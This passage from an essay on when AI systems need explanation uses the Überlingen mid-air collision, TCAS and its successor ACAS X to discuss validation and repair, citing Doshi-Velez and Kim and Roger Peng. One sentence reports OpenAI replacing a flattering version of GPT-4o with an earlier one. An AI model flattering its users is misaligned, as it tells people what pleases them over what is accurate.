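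TCAS had calculated its advice as its designers intended, but German investigators found that the international rules and the instructions for pilots were incomplete and partly contradictory about what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. Doshi-Velez and Kim correctly described collision avoidance systems as computing their output without human intervention, but in this case safety also depended on what two crews did with the output. Years of successful use had validated TCAS mainly in situations where the crews followed it.

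An explanation in the cockpit would probably not have helped. The crews had less than a minute, and Doshi-Velez and Kim note that people making urgent decisions need explanations they can grasp quickly. A clear rule was more useful, and aviation authorities clarified that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

Understanding the system mattered more afterwards, when engineers changed the program so that it would reverse its advice more readily if one crew flew the wrong way. To do that, they had to know how it chose between climbing and descending. The statistician Roger Peng made this point in *When do we need interpretability?* (2017), a reply to Doshi-Velez and Kim. He agreed that nobody cares how Netflix chooses films as long as people like them, but warned that a system can move very quickly from needing no explanation to leaving everyone asking what just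 happened.

A repair doesn't always require that knowledge. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, which is possible whenever an acceptable older version exists. But after Überlingen, airlines could not just switch off TCAS, because flying without it would have been more dangerous.

An exemption based on validation can also lapse when engineers replace the system. TCAS follows rules that people wrote. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers specified the probabilities of different aircraft movements and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer used these to calculate a table of the best advice for a vast number of situations. Decades of flights with TCAS are good evidence that such systems prevent collisions, but not that every entry in the ACAS X table is sound.
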